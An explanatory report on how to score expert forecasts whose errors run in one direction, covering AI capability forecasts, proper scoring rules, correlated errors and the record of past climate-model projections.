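# How to score expert forecasts of AI progress whose errors all run in one direction

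## What a one-sided record is, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, and by late 2026 enough of those dates had passed to check the results. Many forecasters had repeatedly erred in the same direction, most by expecting slower progress than occurred and a few by expecting faster. A one-sided record is a set of forecasts whose errors are all, or nearly all, in the same direction.

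The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports one such record, from a 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament as including both specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that later happened, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

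Four misses on the same side may mean that these forecasters tend to underestimate progress and that their next forecasts should be adjusted upwards. The misses could also come from a single surprise that made all the forecasts wrong at once. Even a forecaster who does lean one way can be the most accurate one available. Sorting out these possibilities takes some definitions and a little arithmetic, most of it familiar from weather forecasting and economics.

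### Error, bias and accuracy

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, given as a number, a date, a probability or a probability distribution. A projection is a statement of what would happen if certain inputs took given values. For example, an energy model that estimates solar capacity under today's policies produces a projection, and if those policies change, the estimate can be wrong even if the model is sound.

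The signed error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. If a forecaster expects the best system to reach 60% by the end of next year and it reaches 70%, the signed error is +10 percentage points, which means progress was faster than forecast. When the forecast is a date, faster progress gives a negative error. If an event expected in 2030 happens in 2026, the signed error is −4 years. Anyone counting misses in each direction across both kinds of question has to reverse the sign for one kind first.

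Bias is the average signed error that a forecaster's method produces over many forecasts. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes, whatever the sign of the error. A common measure of accuracy for numerical forecasts is the mean squared error (MSE), where e₁ to eₙ are the errors on n questions:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

The connection with bias takes one step. Write ē for the average error and split each error into two parts, ē and the deviation eᵢ − ē. Squaring the sum and averaging over the questions gives ē², plus the average squared deviation, plus a cross term of 2ē times the average deviation. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes, and what remains is

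MSE = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Suppose forecaster A is exactly 5 points too low on every question. A's average error is 5, the variance is zero, and the mean squared error is 25. Forecaster B misses by 12 points each time, alternating between too high and too low. B's average error is 0, and the variance and mean squared error are both 144. A's error is entirely bias and B has no bias, yet anyone choosing between them for planning should choose A. A's errors would also be easier to correct if the 5-point bias persists, which is a big assumption.

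The example is artificial, but such cases are common. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) notes that a sharp but biased forecast can have a smaller mean squared error than climatology, the long-run average that meteorologists use when they know nothing more specific. One-sided errors alone are therefore weak grounds for dismissing a forecaster. The size of the errors, compared with other people's errors on the same questions, matters more.

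If one codes the outcome of a yes-or-no question as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, any probability below 100% leaves a positive error on an event that happened. A list of only events that happened is therefore one-sided whatever the forecaster said. To find a bias in probabilities, one has to include the developments that the forecaster thought possible but that did not happen. Suppose someone gives an average probability of 30% to forty possible developments and twenty of them happen. The average signed error is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is evidence that the forecaster's probabilities tend to be too low. Three of the four AI outcomes in the tournament were benchmark scores, which mostly avoid this problem because a forecaster could as easily have guessed too high as too low.

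The size of an error depends on the scale, and the choice of scale matters a good deal for AI. Much recent forecasting concerns the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which its predicted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve to the model's successes. The 2025 paper found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

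For a quantity that doubles, it makes more sense to count errors in doublings than in hours. A forecast of 2 hours when the outcome is 8 hours misses by two doublings, or about fourteen months of progress at the 2025 paper's rate. A forecast of 2 minutes when the outcome is 8 minutes also misses by two doublings, although the difference is 6 minutes instead of 6 hours. Doublings are still an imperfect unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten.

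Measured outcomes also contain errors. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A forecast that misses by less than the uncertainty in the outcome can hardly be counted as too high or too low.

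### Scoring probabilities

Two formulas do most of the work for probabilities. Let x be the stated probability and y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give them as

Brier score = (x − y)²

log score = −y ln(x) − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

and in both cases a lower number is better. The log score is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of 3.77, while the specialists' 8.6% earns 0.84 and 2.45. Under the Brier score both groups did about as badly as possible. Under the log score the gap is wide, because the specialists had given the event nearly four times the probability.

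Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2 and that many people now use half of it, as this report does. Comparing scores from different sources without checking which version each uses can make a forecaster's error look twice as large.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster does best in expectation by stating true beliefs. For the Brier score this is easy to verify. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability p but states x, the expected score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which rearranges to

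(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is smallest, at zero, when x equals p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 30% but says 10% to sound sober expects a score 0.04 worse than if they had said 30%. This matters for one-sided records because, under an improper rule, forecasts that lean one way might be a sensible response to the incentives, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the world were not mistaken.

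Proper scoring rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare daily forecasts of solar flares from several agencies. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin. A single forecast of 0% for something that then happens is enough to make the log score infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, objected that the log rule treats such an error as "an unforgivable sin". The choice of rule matters for AI forecasts because the outcomes in dispute are often ones to which somebody gave 1% or 2%. It seems wise to compute both scores and to be suspicious of any ranking that depends on which one is used.

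Calibration is a separate property from accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that things given 80% happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, saying 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs, so forecasters can't change it. Someone who expects slow AI progress across the board may have poor calibration but good discrimination, because they correctly rank which achievements will come first but date all of them too late.

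A forecast's score means little without a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and the choice of baseline can change whether the forecaster looks good or bad. Suppose the best system scores 28% on a benchmark one year and 40% the next, and a forecaster then predicts 60% for two years later. The actual result is 70%, so the forecast is 10 points too low, a squared error of 100. "No change" would have missed by 30 points, a squared error of 900, so the forecaster removed 89% of that baseline's error. Continuing the trend of 12 points a year would have given 64%, a miss of 6 points and a squared error of 36, so the forecaster's squared error was nearly three times that baseline's.

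The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, as a group, did not beat either kind of baseline overall on the questions with known answers. This was partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or slow-moving quantities.

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* describes a weakness of forecasting "no change" that a short record hides. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. Through forty-nine quiet years, the second forecaster has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first scores 0.0004 each year. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the averages over the whole period are 0.0196 for the first forecaster and 0.0200 for the second. The log score separates them clearly in that year, because it becomes infinite for the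 second forecaster, but until then the second forecaster does better on every score despite being wrong about the risk.

### How much ten misses on one side prove

The simplest test of a one-sided record is the sign test, which counts how many errors fall on each side and ignores their size. If a forecaster has no lean, so that each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, and if the errors are independent, then their signs behave like tosses of a fair coin. Ten misses out of ten on the high side have probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten on the low side would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is 2 in 1,024, about 0.2%. For nine or more out of ten on one side, the two-sided probability is 2.1%. For four out of four, the length of the tournament record, it is 12.5%, which is weak evidence of a lean.

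Both assumptions can fail. The outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of a forecast only if the forecast is the forecaster's median. People who forecast when a technology will arrive often give the most likely year instead, and if the distribution has a long tail of later years, the outcome will fall after that year more than half the time. If the chance of a late outcome is 70%, the probability that ten out of ten outcomes fall on the same side is 2.8%, fourteen times the probability for a fair coin.

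The assumption of independence fails more often, and its failure does more damage. One forecaster's errors on ten benchmarks usually rest on the same few assumptions about computing power and training methods, and if one of these is wrong, all ten forecasts are wrong together. Errors are also correlated when forecasts overlap in time. For example, someone might forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 once at the end of 2020 and again a year later. If progress each year departs from expectation by an independent random amount, the first error is the sum of five yearly surprises and the second is the sum of the last four. Their correlation is √(4/5), or 0.89, so two misses in a row provide little more evidence than one.

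Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, work out what correlation does to an average. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent errors r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. One can therefore ask how many independent errors, m, would leave the average equally uncertain. Setting σ²/m equal to the expression above gives

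m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

This is the effective number of misses. For ten misses with r = 0.5, it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Clemen and Winkler derived the formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) for a decision-maker with several advisers, and they remarked on how low the upper bounds tend to be.

| Correlation between errors | 4 misses are worth | 10 misses are worth | 50 misses are worth | Upper limit |
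|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/r, the value that m approaches as the record grows. At a correlation of 0.5, misses from the same source never count for more than two independent ones, however many there are.

Correlations that high are common among people who forecast the same thing. Diebold and colleagues estimated the correlations between forecasters' errors in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions each quarter, at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth. At the correlations for growth, the survey's forty or so participants are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects comparable figures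 from other fields, including a mean correlation of 0.60 between thirteen managers and sales staff forecasting page sales at *Time* magazine. The survey figures are a better guide to shared error because Broomell and Budescu's are correlations between estimates, which can also agree because everyone is close to the truth.

Neither set applies directly to one forecaster and several AI benchmarks, and nobody can estimate r well from a single record of four or ten questions. An assessor can instead try several values of r and check whether the conclusion still holds. With one-sided records, it often doesn't hold when r is above about 0.3.

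The effective number m describes the precision of the average error, not the behaviour of signs, so using it in the sign test would be a mistake. For r = 0.5, the probability of a one-sided record can be calculated exactly in another way. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared surprise and a private one, all drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution. Any two errors then have a correlation of one half. All ten errors are positive when every private surprise is greater than the negative of the shared surprise. Because the distribution is symmetric, that negative and the ten private surprises are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so the chance that the negative is the lowest is 1/11. The chance that all ten errors are negative is also 1/11. An unbiased forecaster therefore has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of making all ten errors on the same side, compared with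 0.2% if the errors were independent.

The discount also applies to correct forecasts. A forecaster who predicted ten AI developments correctly by relying on one assumption about scaling deserves roughly the credit due for being right about one large thing.

### Outcome percentiles

A point forecast leaves out how likely the forecaster thought other outcomes were. When someone has stated a whole distribution, a better quantity is the outcome percentile, the point in that distribution at which the outcome fell. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) writes it as u = F(y), where F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to values up to and including the outcome y. For example, two people may both give bell-shaped distributions with a median of 60% for a benchmark that ends at 70%. Their signed errors are identical, but the outcome is at the 84th percentile, a mild surprise,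 if the standard deviation is 10 points, and above the 99th if it is 4 points.

For a calibrated forecaster, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, a histogram of the percentiles that piles up at both ends means the distributions were too narrow, a hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a lopsided shape means the forecasts were biased. Because percentiles have no units, they can also be compared across questions about dollars, years or test scores.

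Percentiles can reveal a lean that a count of signs would miss. Suppose that the outcomes of six questions fall at the 97th, 94th, 92nd, 46th, 44th and 41st percentiles. Three are above the median and three below, so a sign test shows no lean. But the low outcomes were just below the median, while the high ones were near the top of the forecaster's range. The average percentile is 69, and a calibrated forecaster would expect about 50. With six independent questions, the standard error of that average is about 12, so the lean is only suggestive, but a table of point errors in mixed units would not have shown it at all.

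Using percentiles does not remove the dependence between forecast errors. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* cautions that errors of forecasts made on the same date may be correlated, which can invalidate the formal tests for evenness. A case where the forecaster is calibrated by construction shows most clearly how serious this problem is.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the results of ten benchmarks on the same day. She gives a 20% chance to a breakthrough in training methods that would put all ten results above the 80th percentile of her forecasts. Without the breakthrough, she expects each result to fall below that percentile, independently of the others. Suppose she is exactly right. Over many such days, her percentiles on each benchmark would be evenly spread, and no test of them would show a fault. But on one day in five, all ten results would land above her 80th percentile.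 A reader who treats the ten results as independent would calculate the chance of this record as one in ten million (0.2 to the tenth power) and wrongly conclude that she doesn't understand the field.

Adding up the log score question by question introduces the same error. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the sum equals the logarithm of the probability given to the whole set of outcomes if the events are independent. The events she forecast are not independent, and she never believed they were, having given this joint outcome a probability of 20%.

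An outsider cannot distinguish her from a forecaster whose method always runs low using those ten results alone. The outsider can tell them apart by comparing their results on questions that both answer after the breakthrough. Her new percentiles should scatter across the whole range again, while the other forecaster's should keep clustering at the top.

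## Climate models: telling a wrong model from wrong inputs

A forecaster whose method always runs low can have the same record as one who failed to foresee a single large event. Climate science has a partial way of telling the two apart. A climate model calculates temperatures from an assumed path of future emissions, so a projection can be wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because emissions took a different path. Modellers publish the path they assumed, and scientists later estimate actual emissions and temperatures. An assessor can then use conditional evaluation, which replaces the assumed inputs with the actual ones to see how much of the error remains.

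### Seventeen projections, scored twice

The most important input is radiative forcing, the change that an outside cause, such as added carbon dioxide, makes to the balance of energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. It is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling CO₂ produces a forcing of about 3.7. The usual measure of how strongly temperature responds is the transient climate response, or TCR. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, define it as the warming when CO₂, rising by 1% a year, has doubled, which takes about seventy years. The deep ocean takes much longer to warm, so the eventual warming from a doubling, the equilibrium climate sensitivity, is larger.

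The real atmosphere has not followed a path of exactly 1% a year, and neither did the early projections. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, therefore calculated an "implied" response for models and observations alike:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in global temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the 3.7 watts from doubled CO₂. If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing grows by 1 watt, the implied response is 1.85°C. ΔF excludes volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, because temperature does not respond at once to a sudden change in forcing.

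The team found eleven early papers that gave both future temperatures and future CO₂, with fourteen projections published between 1970 and 1993. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for a total of seventeen. They also scored the projection in the IPCC's 2007 report but left it out of the main count, because ten years of data was too little to test it. They compared each projection with observations from its publication to 2017, or to its own last year if that came sooner, and counted it as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

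Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with observations on warming over time. Four projected too much warming and three too little, so the errors did not clearly run in one direction. Fourteen were consistent with observations on implied transient climate response (TCR).

The paper also measured skill by comparing the error in a projected trend with the error of forecasting no warming, which is the warming that occurred. For a single trend, skill is therefore about one minus the proportional error. A perfect projection scores 1, and a projection of twice the actual warming scores 0, the same as a forecast of no warming. Any higher projection scores below 0. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed the rate of warming by roughly 30%.

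That average was 0.69 on both tests because correcting the inputs raised the skill of some projections and lowered that of others. The correction did move four more projections into the consistent group.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
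| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

J. M. Mitchell's projection has one of the best scores in the study on warming over time and one of the worst on warming per unit of forcing. His model, like several others from the 1970s, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing immediately, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and makes the response too strong. These models also left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made the forcing too weak, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Syukuro Manabe's projection from the same year lost skill on warming per unit of forcing for the same reason, but it still counts as consistent on that test. Because actual forcing is uncertain, its skill ranges from −0.11 to 0.94, and such wide margins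 make the test easier to pass.

A forecast of no change is also an easy baseline for the later projections to beat. In the early 1970s it was a reasonable guess, since scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades. By 2001 a forecaster could have extended the warming trend of the previous twenty-five years, which would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

### Hansen's Scenario B

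The best-known of the seventeen comes from James Hansen, a NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to the US Senate brought global warming to wide public attention. His paper had three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A, and governments cut them drastically in Scenario C. Scenario B fell between the two, and Hansen called it "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Hausfather and colleagues found that Scenario B overestimated the warming after publication by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes the refrigerants restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Dividing one by the other gives the error that remains once the inputs are right:

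1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, which matches its skill score of 0.79 and is within the uncertainty of the observations. Wrong inputs account for somewhat more than half of the original error.

Some of the remaining 21% comes from comparing different measurements. Model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observational records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface, which rises more slowly. The paper puts the effect at about 7% of the models' trend. If that figure holds for Hansen's model, the excess falls to about 13%.

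The other two scenarios show how rough this correction can be. All three came from the same model, so a perfect correction would give them nearly the same grade. By the same formula, Scenario A warmed about 18% too little per unit of forcing and Scenario C about 70% too much. The formula assumes that temperature keeps pace with forcing. In Scenario A, forcing grew almost twice as fast as it did in reality, and the oceans warmed too slowly to keep up. In Scenario C, forcing was roughly flat after 2000, but the oceans were still responding to earlier forcing, so the world went on warming with almost no new forcing to divide by. Gavin Schmidt, one of the paper's four authors, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction made little difference where forcing rose in nearly a straight line but did not work well for Scenario C.

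### When wrong inputs are no excuse

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, replied in the comments under Schmidt's post that the paper had confirmed what was long obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy. But he argued that checking a forecast means comparing it with what happened, and the observed temperatures were lower than Hansen had forecast.

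Both sides have a case, because they have different users in mind. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know how much warming a given amount of forcing will bring. Hansen's model overestimated this by about a fifth, which is a decent result for 1988. An engineer designing drains in 1988 to last until 2017 needed to know how warm 2017 would be, and would have prepared for 50% more warming than occurred by relying on Scenario B. For the engineer, the emissions path was part of the forecast. Hansen had also ranked his scenarios by plausibility, which is a weak forecast of the inputs, and it was too high.

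A model can therefore do well under conditional evaluation even though its published forecast was wrong. The same would apply to someone who predicts AI capabilities from an assumed growth in computing power. Replacing the assumed growth with the actual growth tests the rest of the model, but readers who planned around the published date would still have been misled.

The correction also has to apply to successes. An assessor who adjusts the inputs only for projections that missed will raise Hansen's grade and leave Mitchell's 0.91 unchanged, which will make the whole record look better than it should.

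The inputs can also err in one direction. If each new set of projections assumes too much growth in emissions, the projected temperatures will be biased upward every time, however good the physics is. Most of the projections that Hausfather and colleagues studied overestimated future CO₂, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) found that more recent inputs also erred in the same direction. It examined baseline scenarios, which describe a future without climate policy, from the collections behind the IPCC's Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports. Between 2005 and 2017, actual emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the Fifth Report baselines and 73% of the Sixth Report baselines.

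To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors, an equation that energy researchers call the Kaya identity:

CO₂ = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

The projections were accurate for population, about right for global energy use per unit of GDP, and slightly too high for CO₂ per unit of energy. Most of the error came from GDP per person, which grew more slowly than projected in every region in the newer scenarios and in every region except Asia in the older ones.

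This makes climate policy a less convincing explanation for why emissions fell below the baselines, which assume no such policy. Climate policy works mainly by making energy cleaner and its use more efficient, and neither factor explains much of the gap up to 2017. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 is a better explanation, but only for rich countries. Leaving out those two years removes nearly all of the error in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, but makes little difference in Latin America, Africa or the Middle East.

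Counting scenarios overstates how much evidence there is. The IPCC accepted 1,184 for its Fifth Assessment, including those with climate policy. But in the newer collection, the growth rates up to 2018 are all based on forecasts by the International Monetary Fund, which has tended to overestimate growth. One reason is that recessions are larger than booms, so a forecast that assumes a smooth path will be too high on average. Dozens of baselines that miss in the same direction therefore largely repeat one institution's error.

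Burgess and colleagues also calculated how fast income would have to grow to catch up with the baselines. Suppose a baseline overstated growth by E percentage points a year from 2005 to 2020. For income to reach its projected level by 2040, growth over the next twenty years would have to exceed the baseline's rate by 0.75 × E percentage points a year, because fifteen years of shortfall must be made up in twenty. Even if the baseline's growth rates after 2020 are all correct, its income levels stay too high. This is a good reason to correct the next forecast from the same scenario, whether or not the modellers are still biased.

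The paper recommended updating scenarios more often. In the scenarios for the next generation of models, the highest emissions path is lower than the one it replaces. It has 47% as much fossil and industrial CO₂ over the years 2025 to 2100, according to a tally in Dayboro's *The Quiet Revision, Part Two*. The tally comes from a local news site, and the archive it draws on describes its data as indicative.

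### The slowdown of 1998–2012

In the early 2010s climate models seemed to have a much worse problem. Surface warming had slowed since 1998, and the models had not shown the slowdown. In 2013 the IPCC's *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of the Fifth Assessment Report, compared the observed trend with 114 model runs from the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), in which research groups around the world run their models on the same experiments. In 111 of the runs, the warming from 1998 to 2012 was greater than in HadCRUT4, a British record of global temperature. Warming averaged 0.21°C per decade across the runs, compared with 0.04°C in HadCRUT4.

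If each run were an independent test with an even chance of landing too high or too low, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than once in 10²⁸ tries. But the runs were not independent, mainly because all 114 were compared with the same fifteen years of real weather. The climate varies from decade to decade by itself, as heat moves between the ocean and the surface. Each model run varies this way too, but at random times that are not meant to match the real ones. If the real climate has a cool spell, nearly every run will look too warm.

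If natural variations are as large in each run as in the real climate, and the models are otherwise perfect, the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, so the misses are equivalent to only about 2 independent ones.

A better test treats the real climate as one more run. If the models are right, the observed trend is equally likely to take any of the 115 places in the ranking. At most three runs fell below it, so it ranked among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/115, or 3.5%. Allowing for an equally extreme result at the warm end doubles this to 7%. That is low enough to be worth investigating, but far higher than one in 10²⁸. Even the 7% figure overstates the case against the models, because people chose the years from 1998 to 2012 after noticing that warming had been slow.

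The number of independent tests was probably even smaller. Several runs often came from one model with different starting conditions, and separate models share methods and assumptions. All the runs also used the same emissions scenario after 2005.

The IPCC chapter also compared models with observations over the fifteen years ending in 1998. The world warmed by 0.26°C per decade in that period, while the models simulated 0.16°C, and the observed trend exceeded the trend in 93 of the 114 runs. The models therefore showed too little warming, the opposite of their later error. One reason is that 1998 had a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. This makes a trend ending in 1998 look steeper and one starting then look flatter. From 1951 to 2012, the simulated and observed trends differed by only 0.02°C per decade.

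The IPCC considered three possible causes of the gap: natural variability, wrong forcing and models that respond too strongly. It gave most weight to natural variability. One piece of evidence came from separate model runs that started from the measured state of the climate in the late 1990s or later. In their first years, these runs were 0.05 to 0.1°C cooler than the ordinary runs, partly because some of them reproduced a shift in the Pacific around 2000.

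The evidence on forcing was less clear. The sun had weakened between 2000 and 2009, and small volcanic eruptions had put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The models left out some of this. Using its best estimate of the actual forcing, the IPCC would have expected warming of about 0.12°C per decade (with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.29°C), roughly midway between the models and the observations. But the average forcing in the models was, if anything, slightly lower than that best estimate, apparently because other errors offset the omissions. Conditional evaluation, which had accounted for the error in Hansen's Scenario B, could not explain this one in 2013. The IPCC found signs that some models were too sensitive and suggested lowering near-term projections by about 10%, which was far too little to close the gap.

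Part of the explanation lay in the observations. Thermometers are scarce in the Arctic, which warms faster than the rest of the world, so a record that leaves it out understates the global trend. Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'*, concluded that changes in forcing, ocean heat uptake, natural variability and these gaps in coverage together reconcile the models with the data. They also traced much of the scientific disagreement to different definitions of the slowdown and different datasets. The choice of dataset could even change the sign of the trend. Early in 2012 the British record showed slight cooling since 1998, and some months later a new version showed slight warming.

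Surface temperature reflects only a small part of the climate's heat. BuzzFeed, reporting on the 2017 paper, noted that a layer of ocean 3.5 metres deep holds as much heat as the whole atmosphere. Sea level, which rises as water warms and expands, kept rising during the slowdown at almost the same rate as before.

The IPCC had also forecast with high confidence that, barring a major eruption, most fifteen-year trends in the near future would be steeper than the one from 1998 to 2012. It expected greenhouse gases to keep rising, cooling pollution to decline, the sun to recover from its minimum, and natural variability to be more likely to add to warming than to reduce it. Temperatures set new records in 2014, 2015, 2016, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 record was about 0.25°C above that of 2016, a rise of about 0.3°C per decade. Both were El Niño years, so the comparison is fairly even, but two single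 years are a crude basis for a trend.

Someone who had corrected the models in 2013 by the full amount of their latest error would have projected 0.04°C per decade and been badly wrong. The IPCC's 10% reduction hurt accuracy much less. It was based on evidence about how the models respond to greenhouse gases over many decades, whereas the full correction would have assumed that fifteen years of mostly random variation would continue.

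### Models that run hot

The next generation of models, CMIP6, had a warm bias that was harder to attribute to chance. Its average run has warmed about 25% faster than the world over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. A group of very sensitive models caused the bias. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 27% of the CMIP6 models had a higher equilibrium sensitivity than any model in CMIP5. Many of these "hot" models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

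Earlier IPCC reports mostly averaged the models and used the spread between them as the uncertainty, a practice critics called "model democracy". The Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 stopped doing this for global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that weighted each model by how well it had matched observed warming, then combined that average with a simple climate model tuned to the best evidence on climate sensitivity. This gave 15% to 29% less warming between now and 2100 than the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario. The report's best estimate of the transient climate response was 1.8°C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

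This correction for a one-sided error gave some forecasters less weight instead of subtracting a fixed amount from all of them. The comment *Climate simulations* (2022), published in *Nature*, urged other climate researchers to do the same. A Carbon Brief article by the same researchers gives a simple method, which is to drop every model with a transient response outside 1.4 to 2.2°C. This removes about 40% of the models, and the average of the rest comes close to the IPCC's projection. They still wanted to keep the hot models available, because they put the chance that the true equilibrium sensitivity exceeds 5°C at more than 5%, and anyone studying worst cases needs models that cover that possibility.

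They also suggest a way of using a model whose timing is wrong. To learn what happens to rainfall at 2°C of warming, a researcher can look at each model at the point when it reaches 2°C, whether that is in 2040 or 2070. A hot model may describe a 2°C world well even if it reaches 2°C too early. Someone still has to estimate when the world will reach 2°C, but the model's error in warming speed no longer affects the rainfall estimate.

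Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the screening in a *Nature* reply titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, argue that choosing which models to remove could be criticized as subjective and could introduce its own bias. They kept all the models and estimated one scaling factor, the number by which the average model warming must be multiplied to fit observations from 1880 to 2022. With all the models included, the factor was between 0.94 and 1.04, depending on the temperature record. With the hot models removed, it was between 1.02 and 1.12, so the remaining models warmed slightly too little on average.

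So the same set of models looks nearly right over 140 years but seems to overstate warming since 1970 by 25%. The recent period is the better guide to how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, because these gases have dominated the forcing for the past fifty years. Still, a grade for past performance depends heavily on the years chosen.

Studies published in 2026 reach different conclusions about whether the IPCC chose well. Boardman and colleagues repeated the weighting exercise with data up to 2024. They plotted the transient response of 31 CMIP6 models against each model's warming since 1975, fitted a straight line, and read off the response that corresponds to the observed warming. They got 1.81°C, almost exactly the IPCC's figure, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Stopping in 2019 gave 1.76°C, so the five extra years, including the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024, raised the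 estimate by only 0.05°C. Earlier studies using much the same method had found about 1.7°C. Boardman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to an upward revision of the British temperature record, which had a larger effect than the record-breaking years.

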